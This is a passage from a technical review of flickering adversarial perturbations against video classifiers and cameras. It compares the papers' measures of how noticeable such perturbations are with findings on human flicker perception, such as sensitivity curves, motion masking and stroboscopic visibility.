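The smoother juggling clip has an average tint of about 19 levels, compared with 8 in the other clip, but its tint changes by only about 6 levels per frame, compared with 12. If Pony and colleagues are right that the smoother clip is less noticeable, thickness alone ranks the two clips in the wrong order, and so would any measure based only on the average size of the perturbation.

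Roughness alone isn't enough either, since a constant tint has a roughness of zero even if it turns the whole video orange. A reader therefore needs both scores, but a perturbation that scores lower on one often scores higher on the other, and the paper gives no rule for combining them. Pony and colleagues also tried a series of settings between the two extremes, but they leave users to choose a balance for each application. To work out how much extra thickness would cancel out a given reduction in roughness, someone would have to test viewers on many combinations of the two.

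### From one video to every video

The lowest scores come from perturbations made for a single video. Pony and colleagues also made perturbations that work on any video of one kind of action, and universal ones that work on any video. The time-invariant version works even when it starts at an arbitrary moment. This is necessary for an attack using a lamp, because nobody can synchronise the lamp with the frames that the classifier receives. R(2+1)D, MC3 and R3D are other video classifiers, which take 16 frames at a time.

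| Perturbation made for | Classifier | Videos misclassified | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One video | R(2+1)D | 93.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| One kind of action | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Any video | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any video | R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| Any video | MC3 | 77.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| Any video | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% | 25.5% |
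| Any video, any starting moment | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

A thickness of 1.0% is an average tint of about 2.5 levels, and 18.0% is about 46 levels. On a typical screen, raising a mid-grey area by 46 levels roughly doubles its light. The median participant in Sen and colleagues' study noticed a change to the whole panda picture at 9.5 levels. The universal perturbations are about four to five times as strong, though this comparison is rough because the change to the panda picture was not an even tint and didn't flicker.

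For three of the four classifiers, the universal thickness values also mostly reflect the cap that the researchers chose. In a separate table with the same success rates, the tints were capped at 20% of the pixel range and averaged about 18% for these classifiers, so nearly every tint must have been close to the limit. Lowering the cap to 5% reduced the success rate on I3D from 93.0% to 26.2%, so an attacker can't simply weaken a universal perturbation until it is invisible and expect it to work as well.

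Pony and colleagues also shuffled the universal tints at random across frames and colour channels. Shuffling keeps the same values, so it doesn't change the thickness, but the success rate on I3D fell from 93.0% to 42.0%. The order of the tints therefore affects the classifier, and it should matter to a viewer too, but thickness doesn't measure it.

### The lamp

In a real-room test, Pony and colleagues sent the tints over Wi-Fi to a coloured LED bulb while a camera filmed someone at 25 frames per second. The bulb normally shone at half its maximum brightness so that dimming it could produce negative tints. It couldn't change colour instantly, so the tints had to change fairly smoothly. Low roughness therefore has a practical use unrelated to human vision, just as low TV helps a printer and camera reproduce a pattern accurately.

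When the researchers knew the scene in advance, they could design a pattern for it. They filmed someone ironing, found a perturbation for that recording, and used it in a similar scene with different clothes and a different camera position. The classifier's output changed to "drawing". They describe this perturbation as small, but say that a human observer can see the universal pattern, which needs no knowledge of the scene.

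A pattern's thickness and roughness describe the numbers sent to the bulb. The added light does not tint the picture evenly, because a white shirt reflects much more of it than a black coat does. Someone in the room may also see the bulb itself.

### What viewers noticed

Neither the paper nor its supplement describes a controlled test with viewers, though Pony and colleagues posted videos for readers to judge. One version of the abstract calls the perturbation "practically unnoticeable", but the version in the conference proceedings says only that it may be unnoticeable in some cases.

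In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether people notice an attack that changes a single frame of a video, and compared it with their own implementation of the flickering attack. Fifteen participants watched an original clip and then an altered copy, for three seconds each with a grey screen in between, and said whether they had noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the same original twice, to measure how often people report a difference that isn't there.

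Participants easily detected the flickering attack, but they reported a difference less often for videos with one altered frame than for identical pairs. That gap must be due to chance or to how people guessed. The altered frame lasted only 33 or 40 milliseconds in the video. When participants instead saw it as a still picture for two seconds, they detected the stronger perturbations fairly easily.

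The result goes against the expectation that confining a change to a few frames would make the attack noticeable. But it doesn't show whether a flash is harder to see than a flicker, because the single-frame attack used fine noise and the flickering attack used a tint. The noise was also weak on average. With a cap of 16 levels and one altered frame out of 32, its thickness is at most 0.2% and its roughness at most 0.4%, if both formulas are averaged over every pixel. The flickering attack's average scores on single videos were 1.0% and 0.83%. If Hwang and colleagues' version was about as strong, both measures would rank the two attacks correctly.

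One reason to be cautious about the comparison is that Hwang and colleagues were promoting a competing attack. They also don't give the thickness or roughness of the flickering videos they showed, and their participants knew they were looking for a difference and saw the original each time. The test shows that people can detect the flicker under those conditions, but it doesn't show whether someone watching only the altered video would notice it or think anything was wrong.

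### Reuse in video compression

Chang, Sheybani and colleagues (2023) used the same two penalties in *NetFlick* to attack video compression. A compression program saves space by storing how each frame differs from earlier ones. Sudden changes of tint make the frames harder to predict, so the compressed file becomes larger and the picture worse. Chang and colleagues copied both penalties unchanged, including the term for spikes, gave them a single shared weight, and called them an "undetectability constraint".

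Chang and colleagues also capped the tint at 0.2, citing Pony and colleagues for the value, but they don't give the pixel scale. On the scale of −1 to 1 that Pony and colleagues used for I3D, 0.2 is 10% of the range, or about 26 levels. On a scale of 0 to 1, it is 20%, or 51 levels. Either limit is far too high to guarantee that a tint is invisible, although the penalties may have kept the actual tints well below the limit. Chang and colleagues describe the patterns as imperceptible but report no test with viewers.

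Thickness and roughness describe the tint before compression, but the viewer sees the video after compression, which the attack is designed to damage. A viewer might notice that damage even if the tint were too faint to see. In a test with a real bulb, the file size per pixel rose by up to 1.6 times, and picture quality fell by up to 6.5 decibels on a standard scale, which corresponds to about 4.5 times the average squared error.

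### Still patterns and the nuclear norm

Other researchers measure only the perturbation's size. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) reports the mean absolute perturbation, which is close to thickness, and states that a lower value means the perturbation is less perceptible. That score doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so it can't measure flicker.

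Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, try to make an object detector overlook the people and objects in fixed-camera footage by adding the same pattern to every frame. They argue that attacking each frame separately produces flickering perturbations, which are less stealthy. Because their pattern never changes, its roughness is zero, however strong it is.

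Jacob and colleagues shape the pattern inside the frame by penalising its nuclear norm. Any grid of numbers can be built by adding layers, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of these layers, called singular values. Penalising it favours patterns made from a few layers, such as stripes or plaid. The researchers also add a second penalty, based on the squared 2-norm, to limit the pattern's overall size.

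The nuclear norm measures a kind of simplicity that has little to do with smoothness. The 4-by-4 tint, split and checkerboard with changes of 2 levels each consist of a single layer and have a nuclear norm of 8, but their absolute TVs are 0, 16 and 96. The nuclear norm depends more on direction. A horizontal line of four pixels, each changed by 4 levels, also has a nuclear norm of 8. If the four pixels lie on the diagonal, the 2-norm is the same, but the pattern needs four layers and its nuclear norm is 16. People are somewhat less sensitive to diagonal stripes than to horizontal or vertical ones, so if anything this penalty is lower for the directions that people see better.

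Jacob and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that kept only the strongest layer. On street footage from a town in Michigan, this lowered the average nuclear norm from 37.9 to 14.3, but it also made the attack less effective. The detector found 42% as many objects as in the clean video, compared with 19% under the full attack.

Jacob and colleagues judge how perceptible the patterns are by the mean absolute perturbation, which here is summed over the three colours and averaged over the pixels. Their pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this measure can't exceed 3. Yet the results table includes averages of 4.0 and 14.6 for an older attack, which must be in some other unit. They conclude that their own attack is stealthy because its values are low. They also note that its changes are mostly in the background, where they expect them to look natural, but they report no test with observers.

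A roughness of zero is weaker evidence that people won't notice the pattern than it would be for a tint. The pattern stays fixed to the screen, so when a person walks through the scene, different parts of the pattern pass over their clothes. If the camera turned, the whole pattern would seem to slide across the scene. Jacob and colleagues limit their method to fixed cameras.

A measure that follows motion can detect this effect. *FeatureFool* (2025) uses one called temporal inconsistency, which researchers had developed for another purpose. It predicts each frame by shifting the previous one according to the motion in the video, then averages the squared differences between the predicted and actual frames. For a tint over a scene whose motion is predicted perfectly, the result depends only on the squared changes in tint, much like the first part of the roughness penalty. For a still pattern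 over a moving person, the result is above zero.

*FeatureFool* interprets higher temporal inconsistency as adversarial flicker. With the classifier C3D, temporal inconsistency rose from 2.0 at the weakest attack setting to 10.6 at the strongest, while structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, measured frame by frame, fell from 0.92 to 0.39. Because the frames themselves also became much more distorted, these figures can't show how much of any visible change a viewer would attribute to flicker.

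## When can people see a perturbation flicker?

People see flicker best when a light brightens and dims about eight times a second. Faster flicker is harder to see, and at around 60 cycles per second the light looks steady. In a 25-frame-per-second video, a tint can complete at most 12.5 cycles per second, so it can't flicker too fast to be seen. Roughness depends on changes per frame, not per second, so how well it matches human vision varies with the frame rate.

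### Sensitivity to slow and fast flicker

Vision scientists measure temporal contrast sensitivity much as they measure sensitivity to stripes, but with a patch of light whose brightness rises and falls. Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues (2024), in *elaTCSF*, quote a formula for this sensitivity from an industry standard for displays:

S(f) = 148.7 · |(1 + 2πi · 0.00267f)^(−15) − 0.882 · (1 + 2πi · 1.834 · 0.00267f)^(−16)|

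Here f is the frequency in hertz, i is the square root of −1, and the bars give the size of the complex number between them. The constants come from measurements that de Lange published in 1958, in which observers looked straight at a patch about two degrees wide.

The formula subtracts a slow response from a fast one. When the light changes slowly, both responses keep up with it and largely cancel out. At about 8 Hz, the slow response lags so far behind that subtracting it increases the combined response. At much higher frequencies, both responses are weak.

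| Cycles per second | Sensitivity | Lowest visible contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 2.6% |
| 3.1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 172 | 0.58% |
| 12.5 | 149 | 0.67% |
| 30 | 27 | 3.7% |
| 60 | 0.8 | none |

Other sources put the peak at different frequencies. *A Survey on Perceptually Optimized Video Coding* (2021) gives about 5 Hz, and *Temporal filtering of luminance and chromaticity in macaque visual cortex* (Horwitz, 2021) gives about 10 Hz. Brightness may explain part of the difference, since Ashraf and colleagues found that the fast part of the visual system responds best to higher frequencies in brighter light.

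The flicker fusion threshold is the frequency above which a flickering light looks steady. It usually refers to a light that switches fully on and off. By the formula, sensitivity falls to 1 at about 58 Hz, so above that people can't see flicker even at maximum contrast. Fainter flicker disappears at lower frequencies, such as about 32 Hz for a contrast of 4.4%.

A cinema projector flashes each frame of a film two or three times, which raises the flicker of the projector's light to 48 or 72 flashes per second. Repeating frames wouldn't hide an adversarial tint, though. If the tint alternates from one frame to the next in a film of 24 frames per second, it still flickers at 12 Hz, because repeated flashes of a frame have the same tint. (Light that flickers above the fusion threshold can have other visible effects when something moves.)

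### An experiment with 16 observers

Cai and colleagues wanted to predict a faint flicker on screens that change their refresh rate to match a video game's frame rate. These screens are slightly brighter at some refresh rates than at others, so switching between rates makes the picture flicker.

The researchers switched a 55-inch television between 30 and 120 refreshes per second, at eight rates from 0.5 to 14.9 Hz. In a dark room, observers saw discs 0.5, 1 or 16 degrees wide, or a plain field filling the screen. The researchers couldn't set the flicker's contrast directly, but it grew as the picture got darker, so observers first adjusted the brightness until they could just see the flicker. They then saw pairs of intervals, one steady and one flickering, and chose the flickering one. The threshold was the contrast that gave 75% correct answers.

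Sensitivity peaked at around 8 Hz for every size and was higher for larger areas. Above 8 Hz it fell quickly for the small discs but much less for the large ones. An adversarial tint covers the whole picture, so people may see it more easily than the formula predicts, especially near 12.5 Hz.

Only four of the 16 people did the test at all eight frequencies. Ten others did only the four lowest and two did only the four highest, so the upper end of the curve is based on only six people. The pictures were also very dim, at about 0.5 to 4 candelas per square metre, and brightness changed along with contrast.

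### Brightness and the corner of the eye

In dim light, sensitivity rises with the square root of brightness, so flicker is about twice as easy to see in a picture four times as bright. In bright light, sensitivity stays roughly constant. The fusion threshold also rises with brightness, by about the same number of hertz for every tenfold increase, though Ashraf and colleagues cite studies in which it eventually levels off. Fusion thresholds in the earlier measurements that Cai and colleagues gathered range from about 8 to 94 Hz, so 58 Hz is only a typical value.

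Researchers have disagreed for more than a century about whether people see flicker better in the corner of the eye. In some experiments, the fusion threshold was highest 10 to 30 degrees from the point of gaze. In others, it fell steadily with distance from that point. Cai and colleagues suggest that overall sensitivity declines away from the point of gaze, but less for fast flicker, so a large, bright field can flicker most noticeably to the side. Their model fits two sets of measurements that show this pattern but contradicts a third, and they can't explain why the third differs.

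If the pattern holds, a viewer watching a juggler's hands could notice a tint flickering near the edge of a large, bright screen. Thickness and roughness do not depend on where the viewer looks.

### How roughness compares at different frame rates

To compare roughness with the sensitivity curve, suppose a tint follows a sine wave of frequency f in a video with F frames per second, so that δₜ = A sin(2πft/F). The change from one frame to the next is then

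δₜ₊₁ − δₜ = 2 sin(πf/F) · A cos(2πf(t + ½)/F).

The change in tint from one frame to the next is a wave of the same frequency, 2 sin(πf/F) times as strong as the tint. The first part of the roughness penalty averages the square of this change, so it equals the thickness penalty times 4 sin²(πf/F). The second part averages the square of the difference between two successive changes, so the factor applies twice and this part equals the thickness penalty times 16 sin⁴(πf/F).

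Neither Pony and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues compare roughness with sensitivity. The table below combines their formulas to give the roughness penalty for a tint with a thickness penalty of 1.

| Cycles per second | Sensitivity | Penalty at 25 frames/s | Penalty at 60 frames/s | Penalty at 120 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 172 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 12.5 | 149 | 20 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
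| 30 | 27 | – | 20 | 6 |
| 60 | 0.8 | – | – | 20 |

At 25 frames per second, roughness and people's sensitivity to flicker both rise with frequency up to about 8 Hz. Between 8 and 12.5 Hz, roughness nearly doubles while sensitivity falls by about an eighth. Roughness therefore correctly ranks most flicker in an ordinary video by how visible it is, but exaggerates the differences.

The equal weights that Pony and colleagues normally used suit this frame rate fairly well. If the tint at each frequency were adjusted until it was just visible, a penalty that matched human vision would have the same value at every frequency. Between 1 and 12.5 Hz, the thickness and roughness penalties each vary by a factor of about 20, but their sum varies by a factor of only 5. Because the penalties are squares, that corresponds to an error of a little over a factor of 2 in the strength of the tint. The match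 is probably luck, because it depends on the frame rate.

At 120 frames per second, the roughness penalty for 60 Hz flicker is about 100 times the penalty for 8 Hz flicker, although people see 8 Hz flicker best and can hardly see 60 Hz flicker. A search that minimised roughness on such a screen would therefore avoid the frequencies at which flicker is hardest to see. The same would apply to a lamp that can change more than a hundred times a second. The bulb in the experiment by Pony and colleagues followed a pattern made for a camera at 25 frames per second, so the intended flicker stayed at or below 12.5 Hz, well within the visible range.

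Frequencies also distinguish the steady flicker between +1 and −1 from the single flash of 8, two eight-frame patterns that had the same thickness and roughness. If the eight frames repeat at 25 frames per second, the steady flicker consists of one wave at 12.5 Hz. The flash contains an equally strong wave at 12.5 Hz and three others, each twice as strong, at about 3.1, 6.3 and 9.4 Hz. The flash should therefore be easier to see.

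### The juggling clips

We can also use the sensitivity curve to check Pony and colleagues' claim that the smoother of their two juggling clips is less noticeable. For a sine wave, the reported roughness is about 2 sin(πf/F) times the thickness, so we can estimate a typical frequency from the ratio of the two scores. Multiplying the thickness by the sensitivity at that frequency gives a rough estimate of how visible the flicker is.

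| Clip | Thickness | Implied frequency | Sensitivity | Thickness × sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juggling, thickness penalty only | 2.97% | 7.6 Hz | 171 | 508 |
| Juggling, roughness penalty only | 7.45% | 1.2 Hz | 43 | 323 |
| Supplement, thickness penalty only | 0.87% | 6.3 Hz | 161 | 140 |
| Supplement, roughness penalty only | 1.66% | 1.4 Hz | 51 | 85 |

In both pairs, the thinner tint comes out about 1.6 times as visible as the smoother one, which supports their judgement. Without a roughness penalty, the search ended up close to the frequency people see best.

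The estimate treats each tint as a single wave in shades of grey, but the real tints mix frequencies and colours. The juggling tints are also so far above the threshold that a curve measured with barely visible flicker may be unreliable for ranking them.

### Is a thickness of 1% visible?

The attacks on single videos had an average thickness of 1.0%. On a typical screen, light is proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, so a small percentage change in the pixel value changes the light by 2.2 times that percentage. At mid-grey, 1% of the full range is 2% of the pixel value, so the light changes by about 4.4% on average.

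The average size of 4.4% is more than seven times the 8 Hz threshold of 0.58%. This comparison slightly understates the flicker, because a threshold refers to the peak of a wave, and a sine wave with an average size of 4.4% has a peak of 6.9%. The average roughness of these attacks was 0.83%, which implies a typical frequency of about 3.4 Hz. The threshold at that frequency is about 0.9%, still far below the 6.9% peak.

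On a blank grey screen, people should easily see a grey tint with a thickness of 1%. The weakest grey flicker that an ordinary video file can store switches all three colours up and down by one level. Its contrast is about 0.9%, slightly above the 8 Hz threshold.

The formula's predictions can be far off when the size or brightness of the flickering area changes. Across the sensitivity measurements that Cai and colleagues collected, its typical error was 10.3 decibels, or about a factor of three. Their own model, which accounts for brightness, area and distance from the point of gaze, reduced the error to a factor of about 1.5. The average attack would still be visible even if the formula were off by a factor of three, and participants in the test by Hwang and colleagues easily detected their version of it.

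Spreading the flicker over many frequencies would make it fainter at each one. A clip of 90 frames at 25 frames per second can contain 45 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 12.5 Hz. If a random tint with a thickness of 1% were spread evenly over all of them, the wave at each frequency would have a peak contrast of about 1.2%. That is still about twice the threshold at 8 Hz, and the observer would have several waves to notice instead of one. Spreading alone probably wouldn't hide the tint on a blank screen, but it could leave much less flicker for colour or motion to mask.

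### Changing colour without changing brightness

The calculation for mid-grey assumes that red, green and blue rise and fall together. Changing one colour three times as much could give the same thickness. Green supplies about 72% of the brightness of white on an ordinary screen, red 21% and blue 7%, so a thickness of 1% would change the brightness by about 9.5% if it were all in green, 2.8% if it were all in red and 0.9% if it were all in blue.

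An attacker could also raise red while lowering green so that the brightness stays the same. People would then have only the change in colour to notice, which is harder when the flicker is fast. Horwitz reports that sensitivity to colour flicker peaks at a lower frequency than sensitivity to brightness flicker, and traces the difference mainly to the retina.

*Electroretinographic responses to periodic stimuli in primates* reports one person's thresholds for seeing flicker when a red light brightened as a second coloured light dimmed, and vice versa. At 20 Hz, sensitivity was lowest when the two lights were equally bright, so that only the colour changed. At 2 Hz, sensitivity was similar for every mixture of the two. An earlier study cited there found that this drop in sensitivity became less clear as the frequency fell towards 8 Hz. Balancing the brightness of the colours would therefore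 hide flicker less well at the frequencies available in a video of 25 frames per second than at 20 Hz, and least well for a slowly changing tint. The roughness penalty pushes the search towards such slow changes.

Balancing the brightness also doesn't guarantee that nobody will notice, because weak changes can add up. The model by Ashraf and colleagues multiplies the contrast in brightness, red–green and yellow–violet by the observer's sensitivity to each, then squares the three products and adds them. The observer detects the change when the sum reaches 1. A tint at 60% of the threshold in each of the three would contribute 0.36 three times, or 1.08 in total, so it would be just visible even though no part would be visible alone.

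### Flicker on moving objects

In temporal masking, people fail to see a change because other changes happen close to it in time. Television engineers noticed long ago that viewers didn't see a brief loss of detail just after a cut to a new scene. Motion can have a similar effect. In an illusion called motion silencing, dots that are constantly changing colour seem to stop changing when they all move together quickly. According to *Attention moderates the motion silencing effect for dynamic orientation changes*, people fail to detect an otherwise obvious change, and the strength of the effect depends on attention.

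Choi, Cormack and Bovik (2015), in *Motion silencing of flicker distortions on naturalistic videos*, tested the effect on ordinary scenes, including a baseball player, a train and a tractor. They made ten-second videos flicker by switching between high and low compression quality at 3, 5 or 7.5 Hz. Forty-three students followed a moving object with their eyes and continuously rated how visible its flicker was, from 0 to 100. An eye tracker confirmed that they were looking at the object.

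The flicker was much less visible when the object moved fast. For the baseball player, who stands still and then runs, the correlation between speed and visibility was between −0.84 and −0.92 at 5 Hz. The tractor's slow, steady movement made little difference, and in one version the correlation was positive, at 0.56. Students generally saw more flicker at higher frequencies, as the sensitivity curve predicts for this range, but speed mattered more than frequency.

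Motion would probably hide an adversarial tint less well. Choi and colleagues varied the compression quality, which mainly affects fine detail, and asked about the moving object. A tint that covers the whole frame is a broader change, and it also affects still areas, such as the wall behind a running player, where there is no motion to hide it. *Perceptual Characterization of Scan-induced Artifacts in Dynamic 3D Meshes* (2026) reports a similar contrast in animated 3D models. Observers found rapid surface jitter less annoying when the model moved faster, but motion did not similarly reduce the annoyance of holes in the surface. The paper's explanation is that motion masks fine, fast changes better than broad ones.

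In *Eccentricity Effect of Motion Silencing on Naturalistic Videos* (2015), the same three researchers found that flicker could also become less visible far from the point of gaze. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people saw flicker best to the side, but those used plain patches of light, and people see fine detail, such as compression damage, poorly in the corner of the eye.

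Motion also affects the roughness of a patterned perturbation. If the pattern stays attached to a moving shirt, as a printed design would, each pixel on the screen changes as the shirt moves, so roughness would be high even though a viewer might see no flicker. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) deals with this problem in a program that reconstructs videos from reduced data. It penalises changes in the reconstruction error from frame to frame, much as roughness penalises changes in a perturbation. Its measure of flicker, however, includes a check for motion, because errors that move with the scene would otherwise dominate the result.

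### What viewers thought of attacked videos

Few tests have used human viewers to compare attacked videos, and the largest one covered here concerned picture quality. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024), in *IOI*, attacked programs that score a video's quality without access to the original. A developer of compression software could use such an attack to get an undeservedly high score in a competition. The researchers argue that attacking each frame separately with a method for still images causes flicker that viewers notice and find suspicious.

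Their own attack, IOI, also treats each frame separately and has no penalty for changes between frames. It confines the perturbation to fine detail and leaves smooth areas such as sky untouched, on the theory that flicker won't matter if nobody can see the pattern in any frame.

The researchers compared IOI with earlier attacks on twelve three-second videos at 25 frames per second. For each video, they adjusted the strength of the other attacks to raise the quality score by about as much as IOI did. Viewers watched two versions of a video one after the other, on their own screens, and chose the one that looked better. After excluding 200 people who failed a check, the researchers had 8,220 answers from 685 people. They converted these choices into a score for each attack, which is higher when viewers preferred its versions. The table also gives the signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when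 the average squared change is smaller.

| Attack | Viewers' score | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2.97 | 34.3 |
| NVW | 2.16 | 33.4 |
| Korhonen | 2.06 | 33.0 |
| FGSM | 1.95 | 33.1 |
| AdvJND | 1.76 | 34.5 |
| FACPA | 0.87 | 32.9 |
| UAP | 0.19 | 29.8 |

IOI and AdvJND changed the videos by almost the same amount, but viewers clearly preferred IOI, so the location of the changes must have mattered. The versions were easiest to tell apart in a video of branches against a smooth sky, where IOI scored 4.05 and the next best attack scored 2.20. They were hardest to tell apart in a street scene with a noisy background, where two of the older attacks scored slightly higher than IOI. Both results fit what is known about how texture hides patterns.

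Roughness doesn't seem to explain why UAP got the lowest score. UAP is a universal attack that uses one pattern for all images, so its pattern should stay the same from frame to frame and its roughness should be close to zero. Viewers probably liked it least because it was the strongest and covered smooth areas. A steady pattern can evidently look worse than one that changes with every frame.

Shumitskaya and colleagues asked people which of two videos looked better, not whether either one flickered or seemed suspicious, so the answers don't test their claim about flicker. To test it, they would need to compare two versions of a video with equally strong patterns in every frame, one in which the pattern changes between frames and one in which it stays still.

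## Can flicker that is too fast to see still be noticed?

People can notice flicker that is too fast to see, but usually only when something moves. A lamp that brightens and dims several hundred times a second looks steady to someone staring at a plain wall. If that person waves a hand under the lamp or glances past it, they may see a row of images of the hand or lamp. Some attacks use such light to fool cameras, and their designers call it invisible.

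### Stripes that only the camera records

The eye averages light over a few hundredths of a second, so above the flicker fusion threshold a person sees only the average brightness. Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which records a picture row by row, each row collecting light for a short time and starting slightly later than the one above. If the light changes between rows, some come out brighter than others, and the picture has horizontal stripes.

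Suppose a lamp switches on and off 500 times a second and the camera starts a new row every 10 microseconds. One cycle of the lamp lasts 200 rows, so a picture of 3,000 rows has 15 bright stripes and 15 dark ones. A long exposure blurs the stripes away, because each row then averages the light over several cycles, much as the eye does.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used coloured stripes of this kind to make a classifier label a coffee mug as perfume. The attack worked 84% of the time across photographs from many angles. They put no limit on the size of the perturbation because they consider the light invisible "by design". Their evidence for this is two pictures showing the mug as a person would supposedly see it, with and without the attack. They tested no observers and cited no measurements of human vision.

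Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, lit a road sign with a flickering lamp and drove a camera past it. The classifier misread the sign in up to 94% of frames, or up to 97% with a sensor on the car. They support their claim that the flicker is invisible by citing a review by Mankowska, Marcinkowska and colleagues (2021), *Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency*, which puts the limit for seeing flicker at 50 to 90 Hz. But the same sentence in the review's abstract mentions reports that people can tell flickering light from steady light at up to 500 Hz.

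The light in these attacks also contains slower flicker. In the experiments by Sayles and colleagues, the pattern repeated about once per picture, or roughly every 30 milliseconds, so the light contained a wave at about 33 Hz as well as faster ones. By the sensitivity formula for flicker, people can see a 33 Hz wave if its contrast is above about 5%. In the simulated scenes, which Sayles and colleagues matched to their physical set-up, turning the lamps fully on roughly quadrupled the light. A swing between those two levels has a contrast of 60%, so people would miss the 33 Hz wave only if its contrast were less than about a twelfth of that. Whether it was that weak depends on how the stripes were arranged. Guo, Wu and colleagues mention that their lamp could flicker noticeably at the camera's frame rate, and they adjusted the light to avoid this.

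### What happens to thickness and roughness

Roughness keeps rising as a light flickers faster, even after people stop seeing the flicker, so fast flicker is the clearest case against using roughness to measure whether people notice a perturbation. Suppose two lamps switch between the same two brightness levels, one completing 500 cycles a second and the other 8. If we sample their brightness 1,000 times a second, both have the same thickness, but the fast lamp, which looks steady, has more than 60 times the slow lamp's roughness.

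Roughness calculated from the camera's video doesn't show whether people would notice the flicker. The roughness of the recorded perturbation is close to zero if the stripes stay at the same height in every frame, and high if they roll up the picture. Guo, Wu and colleagues describe both cases. The difference depends on how closely the lamp's flicker matches the camera's frame rate, which a pedestrian looking at the sign can't see.

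But anyone looking at the recorded picture can clearly see the stripes, so this kind of attack can be hidden only from people at the scene.

### When an object or the eye moves

Lighting engineers distinguish two effects of rapidly modulated light, which the US Department of Energy defines in terms taken from the CIE, the international standards body for lighting. The stroboscopic effect occurs when something in the scene moves while the observer is still, and the phantom array occurs when the observer's eyes move across a still scene.

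Both turn a change over time into a pattern in space. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second under a lamp that peaks 100 times a second, it travels 2 centimetres between peaks, and the observer may see a row of hands that far apart instead of a smooth blur. At 1,000 peaks a second, the images are only 2 millimetres apart and mostly merge.

The eye can move much faster than a hand, in jumps called saccades that can reach 400 degrees per second. During a saccade at that speed, a lamp that flashes 1,000 times a second leaves images 0.4 degrees apart on the retina, a pattern of 2.5 cycles per degree. This is close to the spatial frequencies people see best. At 20,000 flashes a second, the pattern has 50 cycles per degree, slightly finer than the average limit of 47 that Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk measured for black and white.

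This rough calculation agrees with *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (Hibbard, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a review of why some sights are uncomfortable. It recommends that lamps and screens that dim by switching on and off do so at least 20,000 times a second, which is too fast for people to see the phantom array.

### The stroboscopic visibility measure

Engineers use separate formulas for slow and fast flicker. According to IEA 4E, an international programme on energy-efficient equipment, one covers visible flicker below 80 Hz and the other, the stroboscopic visibility measure (SVM), covers the stroboscopic effect at higher frequencies. To calculate the SVM, an engineer splits the light's variation into sine waves, divides the contrast Cₘ of each wave by the contrast Tₘ at which people just notice the effect, and combines the results:

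SVM = (Σ (Cₘ/Tₘ)^3.7)^(1/3.7)

This is a p-norm with p = 3.7, except that it weights each wave by how easily people notice it. The threshold for a wave of frequency f comes from tests with observers:

T(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.00518 (f − 306.6))) + 20 exp(−f/10)

An SVM of 1 means an average observer notices the effect half the time. The table gives the SVM for a lamp that spends equal time on and off. The last column is for a scene where steady light from other sources lowers the contrast to 60%, the largest swing in the scenes that Sayles and colleagues simulated.

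| Cycles per second | Threshold for a sine wave | SVM, no other light | SVM at 60% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 37% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 73% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

A lamp that switches fully on and off 500 times a second looks steady on a plain wall, but its flicker is well above the threshold for being noticed when something moves under it. This is consistent with reports of a stroboscopic effect above 1,000 Hz when objects are moving, cited in *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* (Mankowska, Grzywinska and colleagues, 2022). The attack light of Sayles and colleagues mixes frequencies and repeats about 33 times a second, so it can include a wave near 100 Hz, where a contrast of 26% is enough to reach the threshold.

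EU rules capped SVM at 0.9, then lowered the cap to 0.4 in September 2024, with an exception for some outdoor and industrial lighting, according to Volta's *Ledverlichting kan flikkeren of stroboschopisch effect vertonen*. Newer lamps in European homes and offices should therefore rarely produce a visible stroboscopic effect. An attacker could ignore the limit, but a lamp that produced the effect would stand out more than it once would have.

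The SVM is a much better guide than roughness to whether people notice fast flicker, but it applies only to ordinary indoor lighting and movements slower than about 4 metres per second. It also measures changes in brightness, while the attacks vary red, green and blue separately. A technical report previewed by GlobalSpec, a supplier of standards, offers no model for flicker in colour alone, because studies suggest that people don't perceive the nerve signals it produces. That may be true when nothing moves, but when the eye moves, red, green and blue flashes land on different parts of the retina, so a lamp that looks white could leave a row of coloured images.

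There is also no established formula for the phantom array. A European measurement project described by EURAMET took only the "first steps" towards one.

### Flicker at 500 Hz

The best-known evidence that people can notice very fast flicker comes from *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (2015). Davis, Hsieh and Lee ran the study to explain unexpected flicker they had noticed while designing a display.

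Ten people in their twenties, including two of the researchers, sat 187 centimetres from a white wall in a dark room. A projector lit a rectangle about 7 degrees wide and 4 degrees high. In the first test, the whole rectangle alternated between bright and black. In the second, one half was bright while the other was black, and the halves kept swapping, which created a sharp edge down the middle. Averaged over time, the rectangle was an even patch of light in both tests.

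A second projector added steady light, which lowered the contrast of the flicker. At each of 17 frequencies from 20 to 1,000 Hz, the observers adjusted the steady light until they could just notice the flicker. They were free to look around.

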